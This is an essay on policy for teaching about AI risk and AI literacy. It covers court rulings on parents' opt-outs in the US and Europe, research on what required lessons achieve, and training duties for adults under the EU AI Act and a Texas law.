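American courts have mostly considered religious objections. In *Yoder*, the 1972 case that Feinberg discussed, Amish parents won because high school would remove teenagers from their community at a formative age and expose them to what the Supreme Court called "pressure to conform". The parents did not claim that attending would force their children to break any religious rule. The Court added that few other religious groups could have made such a convincing case, and that a personal or philosophical rejection of modern life, like that of the writer Henry David Thoreau, would not have been enough.

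Fifteen years later, a federal appeals court read that decision narrowly in *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987). Fundamentalist Christian parents in Tennessee objected to a series of school readers with stories that touched on evolution, telepathy, magic and feminism. A trial judge had let their children leave the reading class and learn the subject at home. The appeals court reversed his ruling because the school had not required anyone to affirm or deny a belief. It held that reading about an idea does not in itself burden religion.

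The most important decision is now the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). Montgomery County in Maryland had introduced five storybooks with gay and transgender characters for pupils from kindergarten to fifth grade. At first it told parents when teachers would use the books and excused children whose parents asked. Within a year it stopped, saying it had too many requests to manage. Parents of several faiths sued, and the Court voted six to three to order the county to notify them and excuse their children while the case continued.

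Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, asked whether the teaching posed "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs the parents wanted to pass on. He said the answer depends on the facts, including the pupils' age and whether the school presents the material neutrally. The books celebrated same-sex weddings, and if a child said that someone born a girl can't be a boy, the county had advised teachers to tell the child that the comment was "hurtful". The county called this mere exposure to ideas. Alito disagreed and added that the label would not settle the matter anyway, which undercuts most of the reasoning in *Mozert*. He also rejected the argument that parents can teach their faith at home or pay for a private school.

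Once parents have shown such a burden, the school must prove that refusing to excuse the child serves an interest of the highest order and goes no further than necessary. Montgomery County failed this test partly because it already excused pupils from other lessons. A district that lets families opt out of sex education would have the same trouble justifying an AI lesson with no opt-out.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts has applied the *Mahmoud* ruling to a case from Lexington. The father of a five-year-old asked the school to excuse his son from its "DEI curriculum" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and the district dismissed the request as too broad, according to a law firm's alert, Krokidas & Bluestein's *Massachusetts Federal Court Applies Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2026). The court considered the case almost wholly controlled by *Mahmoud*, and in December 2025 it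 ordered reasonable efforts to keep the boy away from the content of the books his father had named. Religion Clause's *Lower Court Applies Supreme Court's Classroom Religious Opt-Out Decision* (2025) puts the number of books at ten.

The district also had to give the father copies of planned materials on LGBTQ subjects so he could say which ones he objected to. The ACLU of Massachusetts (2026), a civil liberties group that wants schools to keep teaching this material, stresses that the order is temporary and protects one family. It accepts that *Mahmoud* reaches beyond LGBTQ content, but expects fewer claims to succeed in middle and high schools. A vague religious objection to AI lessons might therefore oblige a primary school to send the parent its materials and wait for a more specific objection.

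### The European test

The European Convention on Human Rights protects more kinds of objection than American law does, but gives objecting parents less relief. Its first protocol requires states to respect parents' philosophical convictions as well as their religious ones. The European Court of Human Rights requires such convictions to be serious and coherent, so a passing dislike of a subject does not count.

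In *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark* (1976), Christian parents objected to compulsory sex education, which Danish state schools taught as part of other subjects, and lost. The Court said that parents may not object even to including such teaching in the curriculum, because otherwise hardly any schooling would be practicable. The state had to convey the information in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner" and could not aim to indoctrinate. The judges also noted that Danish parents could use subsidised private schools or teach their children at home, alternatives that Alito did not think answered parents' objections.

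Humanist parents won in *Folgerø v. Norway* (2007) by nine votes to eight. Norway had merged separate lessons on Christianity and non-religious ethics into one compulsory subject, which gave Christianity more space and treated it in a qualitatively different way. Pupils could skip parts of the subject, but their parents had to study the lesson plans, identify what they objected to and give reasons, which could mean revealing their beliefs to the school. An excused child might also have to stay in the room and watch. The Court found that this partial exemption did not make up for the subject's imbalance.

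### Three objections to a lesson on AI risk

A school might require the lesson in which sixteen-year-olds read about an AI incident and compare two experts' views of it. The cases above concern storybooks, reading books, sex education and religion, so applying them to this lesson requires inference, and judges could disagree.

A parent who says that the lesson will frighten her child would probably lose in both American and European courts. *Mahmoud* protects religious upbringing, and fear is not a religious belief. American parents also have a more general right to direct their children's education, but lower courts have seldom let it override what a school teaches. In *Fields v. Palmdale School District* (2005), an appeals court rejected a claim by parents whose children, aged seven to ten, had been asked about sex in a school survey. In Europe, the parent would have to show that her worry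 amounted to a conviction, and the Danish parents lost even though theirs did. Yet a head teacher has most reason to grant this parent's request. A pupil with severe anxiety needs his own arrangement, whether or not a court would order it, and excusing him does not imply that the lesson is unfair.

The religious objection is more likely to succeed, and much depends on how the teacher handles the subject. Some believers hold that God alone will end the world, and some that only human beings can have minds or souls. In the United States, a family with either belief would probably lose if a teacher explained to sixteen-year-olds that one researcher fears extinction and another does not, because of the pupils' age and because nobody tells them what to think. The family would probably win if a teacher of seven-year-olds said that people are only complicated machines and corrected a child who mentioned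 the soul. The result in cases between these two is uncertain, since the Supreme Court has refused to treat exposure to ideas as harmless in itself. At the European Court of Human Rights, parents would lose even if the lesson made their beliefs harder to hold, as long as it presented those beliefs fairly. They would have a good case against a syllabus that dismissed religious ideas about the end of the world as superstition.

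In the United States, a parent who objects to the lesson as political propaganda has almost no constitutional claim to an exemption unless the objection is also religious. Students have some protection of their own. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court ruled on free-speech grounds that schools could not force pupils to salute the flag. A school therefore could not make a student sign a letter demanding a halt to AI development, though it could probably make the student listen to the argument for one. Beyond that, the parent would have to persuade the school board.

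A father who thinks the course is political propaganda has a better chance under the European standard, because a serious political outlook can count as a philosophical conviction and the ban on indoctrination covers political teaching. He would need to show that the course as a whole, and not just one worksheet, pushed pupils towards one policy. In England he has a simpler remedy, because schools have a legal duty to present political issues in a balanced way. If he is right, excusing his son would not solve the problem, because the rest of the class would still be taught propaganda.

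### What an exemption costs

Exemptions may excuse the pupils who most need the lessons, because parents who think AI risk is a fantasy, or too dark to discuss, are probably the least likely to explain it at home. Some parents will be exceptions, such as an engineer who would rather teach the subject herself.

How much a child loses by being withdrawn also depends on the content. A child who misses a lesson on cloned voices is easier to scam, while a sixteen-year-old who misses a discussion of loss of control loses only some practice in judging experts. Schools therefore have a stronger case for refusing exemptions from AI literacy than from AI-risk education. English law makes a similar distinction, letting parents withdraw children from sex education but not from health education.

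Excusing a pupil also affects the rest of the class. A discussion of whether to slow AI down is better when it includes a pupil whose family thinks the whole thing is hype, because the others have more to argue against. A few excused pupils make almost no difference to the electorate, but whole communities opting out would.

Opt-outs also create practical problems for schools. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Mahmoud*, predicted that the ruling would cause "chaos" and give parents a veto over the curriculum, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court rules parents can opt out children from LGBTQ storybooks* (2025). Montgomery County has since written a regulation on opt-out requests. Katskee and Lupu studied its first half-year in their article *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2026), and argue that such policies may disrupt teaching and considerably change what schools teach. A teacher who has to prepare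 a second activity for three excused pupils may well find it easier to drop the topic.

Schools could more easily excuse pupils whose parents object if AI risk were taught in one or two clearly labelled lessons. If it were spread through English, computing and citizenship, excusing pupils from that topic alone would be almost impossible. The ACLU of Massachusetts advises schools not to put LGBTQ content in a separate unit for convenience, because pupils would lose what it adds to other subjects and to their understanding of one another. This argument against separate lessons is weaker for AI risk, because the lessons are not about pupils' classmates.

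England's rule on sex education could be a model for older pupils. Parents may ask to withdraw a child, but from three terms before she turns sixteen, she can choose to attend anyway. The same rule for AI-risk lessons would let parents protect a frightened eleven-year-old without deciding what a fifteen-year-old may hear about a dispute she will soon vote on.

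## What required teaching achieves

Research on other subjects has found that required lessons usually raise knowledge for a time but change later behaviour much less, and sometimes not at all. A pupil excused from a lesson loses something only if the lesson would have taught her something that lasted, which people on both sides of the dispute over exemptions tend to assume.

### Civics tests and voting

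Starting with Arizona in 2015, 18 American states adopted a rule that high school pupils must take a test of basic civic facts. The questions came from the 100 that immigrants study for the citizenship test, and some states required pupils to pass to graduate. The rule's campaigners hoped it would lead more young people to vote. *The Stubborn Unresponsiveness of Youth Voter Turnout to Civic Education* (Jung and Gopalan, 2023) tested this by comparing the change in turnout in 15 states that had the rule with the change in places that did not. It used 36,627 responses from citizens aged 18 to 22 to a national survey taken after the seven presidential elections from 1996 to 2020.

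The study's best estimate was that the test requirement lowered turnout by 0.2 percentage points, in an age group where about half reported voting. The margin of error runs from a fall of 4.5 points to a rise of 4.2, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. It also covered only one presidential election after the requirement took effect. Some states barely enforced the requirement. Minnesota, for example, leaves the test to schools and districts, which do not report the results. But states that made pupils pass the test did not do measurably better than states that only made them sit it.

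Jung and Gopalan describe two other careful studies. One compared siblings who had taken different amounts of civics, and the other used differences between states in enrolment on advanced courses. Neither found any effect on turnout. Civics exams may do more for knowledge. David Campbell and Richard Niemi found that pupils, especially Latino pupils, knew more about politics if they had taken state civics exams, although other differences between the pupils could explain part of the gap.

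Donald Green and colleagues published a stronger test in 2011. They randomly chose some of 59 high school classes, with more than 1,000 pupils in total, to receive extra teaching about constitutional rights. The pupils who got it learned more about civil liberties but became no more supportive of them. This would disappoint anyone who hoped to produce supporters, but it should reassure parents who fear that a few balanced lessons will win their children over to a cause.

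The democratic argument is that teaching improves voters' judgement, and turnout is also a poor measure of that. A voter who understands what an AI inspector does is no more likely to vote than one who doesn't, but she may choose better. None of these studies measured whether voters chose better.

### Money, drugs and the environment

Researchers have studied some other subjects often enough to average the results of many studies in a meta-analysis. They usually give the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread. An effect of 0.2 means that the average pupil who had the lessons would outscore 58 of every 100 pupils who did not, compared with 50 if the lessons had no effect.

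Tim Kaiser and Lukas Menkhoff (2020) pooled 37 experiments on financial education in schools. Susan Ennett and colleagues (1994) pooled eight evaluations of D.A.R.E., a programme in which police officers taught American schoolchildren to refuse drugs. Van de Wetering and colleagues (2022) pooled 169 studies of environmental education. The table converts their results into how many of 100 untaught pupils the average taught pupil would outdo.

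| Teaching | Knowledge | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Financial education in schools | 63 | 53 |
| D.A.R.E. | 66 | 52 |
| Environmental education | 83 | 66, largely as pupils reported it themselves |

In each subject, teaching improved pupils' knowledge more than it changed their behaviour. The drug figures are the most discouraging because D.A.R.E. existed to change behaviour, and researchers followed some of its pupils for a long time. Steven West and Keri O'Neal pooled 11 later studies in 2004 and found an effect equivalent to 51 out of 100, too small to distinguish from chance. Donald Lynam and colleagues questioned about a thousand young people ten years after sixth grade, when some had taken the course, and found no difference in drug use between them and the rest.

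Two meta-analyses of financial education that include adults seem to contradict each other. Daniel Fernandes and colleagues (2014) reviewed 201 studies and found that financial education explained 0.1% of the differences in people's financial behaviour. Even courses with many hours of teaching had a negligible effect after 20 months. Kaiser and colleagues (2022) pooled 76 randomised experiments, many of them newer, with more than 160,000 people in total. They found effects of about 0.2 standard deviations on knowledge and 0.1 on behaviour. An effect of 0.1 moves the average person from 50 to 54 on the scale above, a small gain that can be worth having if the course is cheap.

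### What the better programmes had in common

Fernandes and colleagues concluded that financial education works best just before a decision, such as a lesson on mortgages for people about to buy a house. A fifteen-year-old who learns about mortgages may forget the lesson in the years before buying one. Lessons on AI policy have the same problem, because most pupils won't be able to vote for years.

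Practice also seems to matter. Ennett and colleagues found that D.A.R.E. reduced drug use less than programmes in which pupils talked to one another and rehearsed what they would say. In a 2019 review of climate education, Martha Monroe and colleagues found that successful programmes made the subject personally relevant and had pupils do something with it, such as discussing it or working on a local project. Tests of facts can discourage this kind of teaching. Jung and Gopalan cite research showing that civics lessons narrow to whatever the test measures. They also cite teachers who say that standardised tests leave little room for activities such as mock elections.

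How seriously a state carries out its mandate probably matters, though it is harder to measure. Shawn Cole and colleagues (2016) found that older American requirements for personal finance courses had no effect on people's later finances, while requirements to take more mathematics improved them. Carly Urban and colleagues (2020) studied newer and stricter personal finance requirements in Georgia, Idaho and Texas, and found better credit scores and fewer missed payments among young adults. The mathematics result supports the argument for spending the hours on probability instead of AI. The later result is a reason not to judge the teaching of a subject by its weakest mandate.

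### Trials of AI literacy teaching

*The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026) pooled 57 results from 16 articles and found an average effect on AI literacy of 0.89 standard deviations. On the scale above, that lifts the average pupil from 50 to 81. Education researchers often call 0.2 a large effect for a school programme measured by a standard test, so an average more than four times that size is a reason to check what the researchers measured.

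Studies of AI teaching have often relied on pupils' ratings of their own AI literacy. Hargis, in *Measuring AI Literacy*, summarises a 2024 review of 16 questionnaires and tests. Thirteen asked people to rate their own AI literacy, and three tested it. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan both a self-rating and a test covering the same skills, and found a low correlation between the two. Some teachers greatly overestimated how much they knew, and others greatly underestimated it.

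Two studies published in 2026 reported gains in AI literacy, but the choice of measure limits what we can conclude from them. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 205 pupils before a one-day workshop and 163 after it, at three state high schools. Pupils rated their knowledge and confidence higher afterwards, and the share who knew that Netflix uses AI rose from 38.5% to 65.6%, a real but narrow gain in knowledge. However, the study had no comparison group, and its anonymous questionnaires made it impossible to match each pupil's answers before and after. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had a comparison group and 274 participants. Those who played the part of a language model in training rated their own AI literacy about 0.6 standard deviations higher than the others did, but this doesn't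 show that they would spot more errors in a chatbot's answer.

The most informative school study, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), observed how pupils used a chatbot. The researchers gave a two-hour workshop to pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes, then practised improving requests to a chatbot. Two days later, these pupils and others who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. The researchers supplied a ready-made request for each problem, but half of the requests left out information the chatbot needed.

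Trained pupils accepted 51.5% of the faulty requests, while untrained pupils accepted 66.7%. When trained pupils accepted one, they asked a follow-up question about twice as often (59.2% against 27.9%). Their final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, against 10.3 for untrained pupils. A randomly chosen trained pupil would outscore a randomly chosen untrained one about 62% of the time. Pupils' ratings of their own skill predicted neither their behaviour nor their marks.

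There are reasons for caution about this result. The school assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. If those were the less committed pupils, their absence would make the workshop look more effective than it was. Clerc and colleagues also tested everyone only two days after the workshop, with the chatbot switched on. They do not claim that anyone learned more science.

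Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 final-year pupils in Estonia to read either a general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text, which took about four minutes and explained how ChatGPT works and its limits. The pupils then worked on eight mathematics puzzles, each with a suggestion from ChatGPT, and half the suggestions were wrong. Those who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the correct suggestions, compared with 19% for the others. Overall, they made the right decision about 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the others, yet they felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it.

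A trial of 36 people can reliably detect only a very large effect, around 0.9 standard deviations, so it can't show that short texts never help. The trial left out five other pupils because they finished the text in under 30 seconds.

Studies of older learners are no more conclusive. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (November 2025), trainees in a robotics programme, including navy personnel and community college students, did better on quizzes after each unit but no better on a general test of AI literacy. In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), both interactive and static tutorials raised scores on knowledge questions, by amounts that varied by topic. In *From Understanding to Creation* (2026), Shehu describes a semester-long university course she designed and taught, in which students progressed from intuitive reasoning to building and defending AI projects. The evidence is her own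 grading of students' work, from classes of up to 40.

Only two studies, by Clerc and colleagues and by Puppart and Aru, recorded how school pupils responded to a chatbot's mistakes, and neither followed the pupils for as long as a week. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a proper test would need random assignment, a group that gets no teaching, and a delayed check on how people actually use AI. The paper cites research on misinformation in which the protection from training weakened after about 13 days unless people had a refresher.

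### Scepticism, confidence and enthusiasm

The Estonian pupils became more suspicious of ChatGPT without becoming better at telling when it was wrong. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports a similar result from experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. Participants sorted geometric shapes with help from an AI system whose advice got worse during the experiment. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to harm it. A lesson that tells pupils not to trust AI may therefore leave them no better off than one that encourages them to trust it.

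More knowledge can also make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which everyone who used ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and the people who knew most about AI overestimated most.

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, based on several studies and data from 27 countries. These people did not think AI was more capable or more ethical than others did, and they feared its effect on humanity more. But AI seemed more magical to them, and filled them with more awe, than it did people who understood how it worked.

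The finding is a correlation across people and does not prove that a lesson will reduce anyone's enthusiasm. Bergh and colleagues found slightly more interest in AI careers after their workshop, and in *Train Yourself as an LLM* trust in AI fell significantly in both the trained group and the comparison group. But the correlation is a warning to ministers who want AI lessons so that more workers will adopt AI. If they judge the lessons by adoption, they may rate a course poorly because it taught pupils well. Campaigners who would count falling adoption as success could also misjudge a course, since a pupil can lose her awe of chatbots and still have good reasons to use one.

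### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of AI-risk education worry that pupils who hear about extinction will stop caring about deepfakes, bias and surveillance. An essay in the science magazine Undark made a political version of this argument, that AI companies find it far cheaper to draw attention to a hypothetical threat than to deal with immediate harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people less concerned about present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. All then rated their concern about various AI risks.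 The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried participants more throughout.

Hoes does not seem to have wanted this result out of sympathy for people who fear extinction. In her own summary, she called the subject "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post by a writer who takes extinction seriously, quotes that summary. The writer found the phrase offensive but pointed out that any bias she had would have worked against the finding, which he welcomed. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the public debate should not be "either-or".

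The experiments provide convincing evidence about concern, at least for adults who have just read a few headlines, but they do not address Undark's objection about how companies and legislators use limited time and money. Schools have limited time too. Pupils may care just as much about deepfakes after an hour on extinction, but that hour could have been spent teaching them what to do about deepfakes. Bergh and colleagues found that 82.4% of the pupils in their study had seen a deepfake, but only 34.1% felt confident that they would know what to do if they became the subject of one.

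Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment with school pupils, or one conducted since the Hugging Face breach. Repeated lessons from a teacher might affect pupils more than a headline does, and headlines about a real breach might affect adults more than the experiment's headlines did.

### Children's fear, from nuclear war to AI

In the early 1980s the psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack reported that many of the more than a thousand American pupils they had surveyed were deeply afraid of nuclear war. Their sample was not representative, and critics complained that the questions invited alarming answers. The psychiatrist Robert Coles, who interviewed children from many backgrounds, thought the fear was concentrated among the children of well-off parents who were worried about the bomb.

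Better surveys confirmed that worry had grown. In the University of Michigan's national survey of high school seniors, the share who often worried about nuclear war rose from about 7% in the mid-1970s to about 31% in 1982. The rise came during a new arms race and heavy news coverage, before most schools had taught anything about the subject, so leaving it out of lessons did not prevent the fear. But the figures do not show that lessons would have reduced it, and the few evaluations of nuclear education from those years were mostly too small to answer the question.

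Climate change is a more recent comparison. Caroline Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it affected their daily lives. Respondents who thought their governments were failing to act were more distressed. The Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala (2015) surveyed 624 high school pupils and found that those who thought their teachers took their worries seriously and also talked about solutions were more likely to feel a constructive kind of hope. The survey cannot show which caused which, because hopeful pupils may see their teachers more kindly.

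There is little data on how young people feel about AI. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, 41% of Americans aged 13 to 28 said AI made them anxious and 36% said it excited them. The question did not separate fear of extinction from fear of losing a job or being caught cheating. Bergh and colleagues found that their workshop, which covered deepfakes and careers but not extinction, barely changed how pupils felt about AI. Pupils' worry about AI's effect on their own jobs changed by an amount the survey could barely detect, and their views on whether AI would be good for society did not change measurably. Both surveys predate the events of summer 2026, and no representative survey of schoolchildren's fears seems to have been published since.

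People have made confident claims despite that gap. In *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI*, an opinion article of September 2026, Bernard and McNall warned that when adults brush off a child's anxiety, it "goes underground and grows exponentially", but they gave no data. McNall founded a company that provides character education programmes for schools, so she gains if schools agree with her.

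Part of their argument is sound. Pupils will hear about AI even if schools don't teach it, since 74.1% of the Australian pupils got information about AI from social media and only 35.6% from teachers. A child who has seen a claim that everyone will die by 2030 and has no informed adult to ask about it is in a bad position. Ojala's results also fit the claim that dismissing a worry is a mistake.

The claim that anxiety grows unless a school addresses it is much weaker, and it does not follow that schools should address it with the whole class. Lauren Harvey and colleagues (2023) studied eight lessons in managing emotions in a trial with 1,071 Australian teenagers. Soon afterwards, pupils who had taken the lessons reported more anxiety and depression than those who had not, though most of the difference had faded six months later. Lessons meant for everyone can evidently make some pupils dwell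 on feelings that would have passed.

Bernard and McNall's advice to teachers is better than their theory. They suggest asking a frightened child, "What have you heard, and what part is bothering you?", which suits a conversation the child has started. Their model answer, that clever people are worried and are slowing down for that reason, needs more care, because Amodei had called for a slowdown but the industry as a whole had not agreed to one. A pupil who found that out might feel misled.

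### What carries over to lessons on AI risk

No published trial appears to have tested a school lesson on loss of control over AI or human extinction. Predictions about the effects of such lessons, including long-term effects, therefore rely on evidence from teaching other subjects, some more comparable than others.

Pupils forget what they learn about mortgages and constitutional law, and they will very probably forget what they learn about AI, including what Evan Hubinger said in 2026. AI lessons will probably also leave pupils feeling better informed than they are, as lessons in other subjects do. If anything, this will be harder to notice with AI risk, because a pupil who overrates her knowledge of chatbots can discover this when one misleads her, while a pupil who wrongly thinks she understands the dispute about superintelligence may never find out.

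The failures of D.A.R.E. are less relevant to lessons about AI. Drug lessons have to compete with friends, habit and pleasure. A lesson on losing control of AI does not ask pupils to give anything up, so it cannot fail in that way. But it is harder to show that such a lesson worked, because there is no drug use or missed payment to count.

Environmental education is the most misleading comparison for advocates of required teaching about AI. Its good results include making pupils more concerned about well-established problems, but a similar rise in concern after a lesson on AI risk might mean that the teacher was one-sided.

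The closest evidence comes from lessons on judging sources. Sam Wineburg and colleagues (2022) studied 499 pupils in a compulsory government course in one American school district. Some pupils' teachers gave them six 50-minute lessons in "lateral reading", professional fact-checkers' habit of leaving an unfamiliar website to find out who is behind it before reading on. These pupils improved more at judging whether online material was credible than those who had the usual course. Checking the source of a claim about AI takes much the same skill. The study covered one district over a short period, but it shows that five hours within an existing compulsory course can improve pupils' judgement of online material.

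England has time to produce better evidence before its new curriculum begins in September 2028. The government could randomly choose which schools try a short unit on advanced AI first. A year later, it could ask pupils in both groups of schools to explain the best argument against their own view and to say how worried they are. To detect a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, the trial would need about 800 pupils if it assigned them individually and several times as many if it assigned whole schools. Either number is a small share of the more than 600,000 pupils in each year group in England.

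## Required instruction for adults

Most pupils who study England's new curriculum will be too young to vote before the 2030s. Until then, today's adults will elect the governments that make decisions about advanced AI, and they already run the companies, offices and hospitals that use it. If voters need to understand these decisions, adults need instruction sooner than pupils do. But adults are not in school, where the state could teach them, and most would deny that the state has the right to decide what they should know.

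### Which reasons for compulsion survive childhood

A school may insist on teaching an eight-year-old not to send secrets to a chatbot, because she cannot foresee what might happen to them. Her mother may know no more about chatbots, but the law lets her decide whether to spend an evening learning. John Stuart Mill defended this difference in *On Liberty* partly by arguing that society has already had a person's whole childhood to make her capable of rational conduct. His argument is weaker for AI, because nobody could have taught today's forty-five-year-olds about chatbots at school. That is a good reason to offer them free courses, but not to make them attend.

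Compulsion also burdens adults more than pupils. A required lesson replaces another lesson in a pupil's day, but an adult has to take the time from work, sleep or caring for someone. If 50 million adults took a course as short as Winnipeg's two-hour module, they would spend 100 million hours on it, about as many as 59,000 full-time employees work in a year.

Danger to other people is a reason to require instruction at any age. Britain makes learner drivers pass a theory test because a driver who doesn't know the rules may kill somebody else. Employers must train staff in safety for a similar reason, since a crane operator's mistake can crush the people below. Both requirements apply only to people who do the activity, so someone who never drives doesn't have to study road signs.

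Some uses of AI resemble driving in this way. An official who approves an AI system's decisions to refuse benefits can harm a stranger by trusting the system too much. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues argue in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) that a human overseer without training or authority can be worse than none, because their presence makes a bad decision look legitimate. But most people who use a chatbot at home endanger nobody, and people who clone voices to steal money don't do it for lack of instruction.

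The other sound reason to require instruction for adults is that they hold a public role. Courts make jurors attend, and a judge instructs them in the law, because a defendant's freedom depends on their verdict. People who seek public office have even less reason to object to required instruction, since they volunteered for the role.

Dabbagh et al. would make AI education compulsory for adults only in special cases, if ever. Otherwise they want employers, community organisations and colleges to offer it, just as adult classes already cover money and health. The paper does not list the special cases, but dangerous work and public office are the obvious candidates.

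### The European Union's duty on employers

The main existing requirement to teach adults about AI is Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to "providers" and "deployers". EduVerse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A shop that answers customers through a chatbot is a deployer, but a customer who asks it about a refund is not.

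The duty covers an organisation's staff and anyone else who operates AI systems on its behalf, which the European Commission takes to include some contractors. The law requires the organisation to act, but does not itself require employees to attend any training.

Article 4 first applied on 2 February 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, replaced the article with a softer version that took effect on 27 July 2026.

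| | From 2 February 2025 | From 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What providers and deployers must do | Take measures to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" | Take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" |
| Level that each person must reach | "Sufficient", which the article did not define | The organisation need not guarantee any specific level for any individual |
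| Duties on public bodies | None in the article | The Commission and member states must support organisations; the Commission must publish practical examples; the European AI Board must adopt recommendations |

Both versions tell organisations to consider what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect.

The Commission had proposed removing the duty from organisations and giving the job of promoting AI literacy to itself and the member states, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Hannes Snellman's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Parliament and data protection authorities resisted this, while the Council, which represents national governments, sided with the Commission. The final text keeps the duty in a weaker form.

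The legislators explained in the new law's preamble that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. This is a fair point about a bakery that uses AI to plan its shifts, but a poor reason to relax the duty for a hospital, where an employee's misunderstanding could injure a patient.

The change may be smaller in practice than the wording suggests. The Commission had already advised that employers need not measure what their staff know. National authorities were not due to begin supervising the duty until 3 August 2026, according to Covington's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*. The stricter wording lapsed a week before enforcement was due to begin, after almost eighteen months in force.

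A separate rule, Article 26(2), is closer to the driving test. It sets more specific competence and training requirements for deployers of "high-risk" systems, as Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains. High-risk systems include some that employers use to recruit or dismiss people. But the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety laws already cover. The EU has relaxed the general duty well before the duty for high-risk uses begins.

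Article 4 also has little to do with losing control of advanced AI. The Act defines AI literacy to include awareness of the "possible harm" AI can cause, which is broad enough to cover the subject, but the duty is tied to the systems that staff use. The Act also exempts research and testing on systems that are not yet on the market. The July breach at Hugging Face began in a test, so the article could exclude the people whose training might matter most for such accidents.

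### Training for officials and legislators

Texas has one of the broadest requirements for public servants. The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to artificial intelligence training programs*, in force since September 2025, requires state employees who use a computer for at least a quarter of their duties to complete a certified AI course every year. Every elected or appointed officer of a state agency must also take the course, regardless of computer use. Local governments must train employees and officials who use a computer that much and have access to the government's systems. A local government that fails to comply may have to repay certain state grants and lose the right to apply again for two years.

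The state's Department of Information Resources certifies the courses. By early May 2026 it had received 87 applications, approved 57 and turned down 21, according to GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*. The department had also published its own free course. Rejecting about a quarter of the applications suggests that certification is more than a formality, though the figures do not measure what people learned from the courses.

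The law requires the courses to explain how AI could help employees with their duties and to teach good practice in using it. The department's standards add responsible use and the reduction of risks, according to Treon's *Texas Opens AI Training Program Certification Process to Vendors*. An official could finish such a course knowing how to summarise a report with a chatbot, but not what to ask a company that wants to sell her agency a system for detecting fraud. Someone who buys or regulates AI needs to know who tested a system, what the tests left out, and who will be harmed if it fails.

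The law covers officers of agencies and local governments but does not mention the legislators who passed it. Legislators can require training of themselves. In the U.S. House of Representatives, *H. Res. 480* (2025) requires every member to complete training in workplace rights during each session of Congress. That training covers members' legal duties to their employees. A course on AI policy would cover questions that members are elected to debate, and the majority could use it to press its views on the minority.

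A parliament could reduce this danger by having members hear from experts who disagree and letting each party choose some of them. It should not bar a member who refuses to attend, since voters chose her and can remove her. Publishing attendance would let voters take her refusal into account.

### Information campaigns

A government can also inform adults without requiring them to go anywhere. In 1987 the British government sent every household a leaflet about AIDS, under the slogan "Don't die of ignorance". People could throw the leaflet away unread, so it did not force anyone to learn, but they could not choose whether to receive it or pay for it through their taxes.

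In January 2026 American legislators were considering a similar campaign about AI. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) lists its planned subjects as jobs for people with AI experience, individuals' rights, how to identify AI-generated content, and how common AI is in daily life. The list does not include large-scale risk. Advice on spotting fakes would need frequent revision as AI improves, since older tips such as counting fingers no longer work.

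Finland's experience gives a better idea of how many people a government can reach, although it promoted a course and not a leaflet. In 2018 the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched *Elements of AI*, a free online course, hoping to teach the basics to 1% of Finns, about 55,000 people. More than that had signed up by the end of 2019. Finland then paid to translate the course for the rest of the European Union, aiming to reach 1% of its citizens, or about 4.5 million people. Enrolments worldwide have passed a million, which is large for a voluntary course but far below that target. Those who enrol are also probably more curious about AI than other people, and many never finish.

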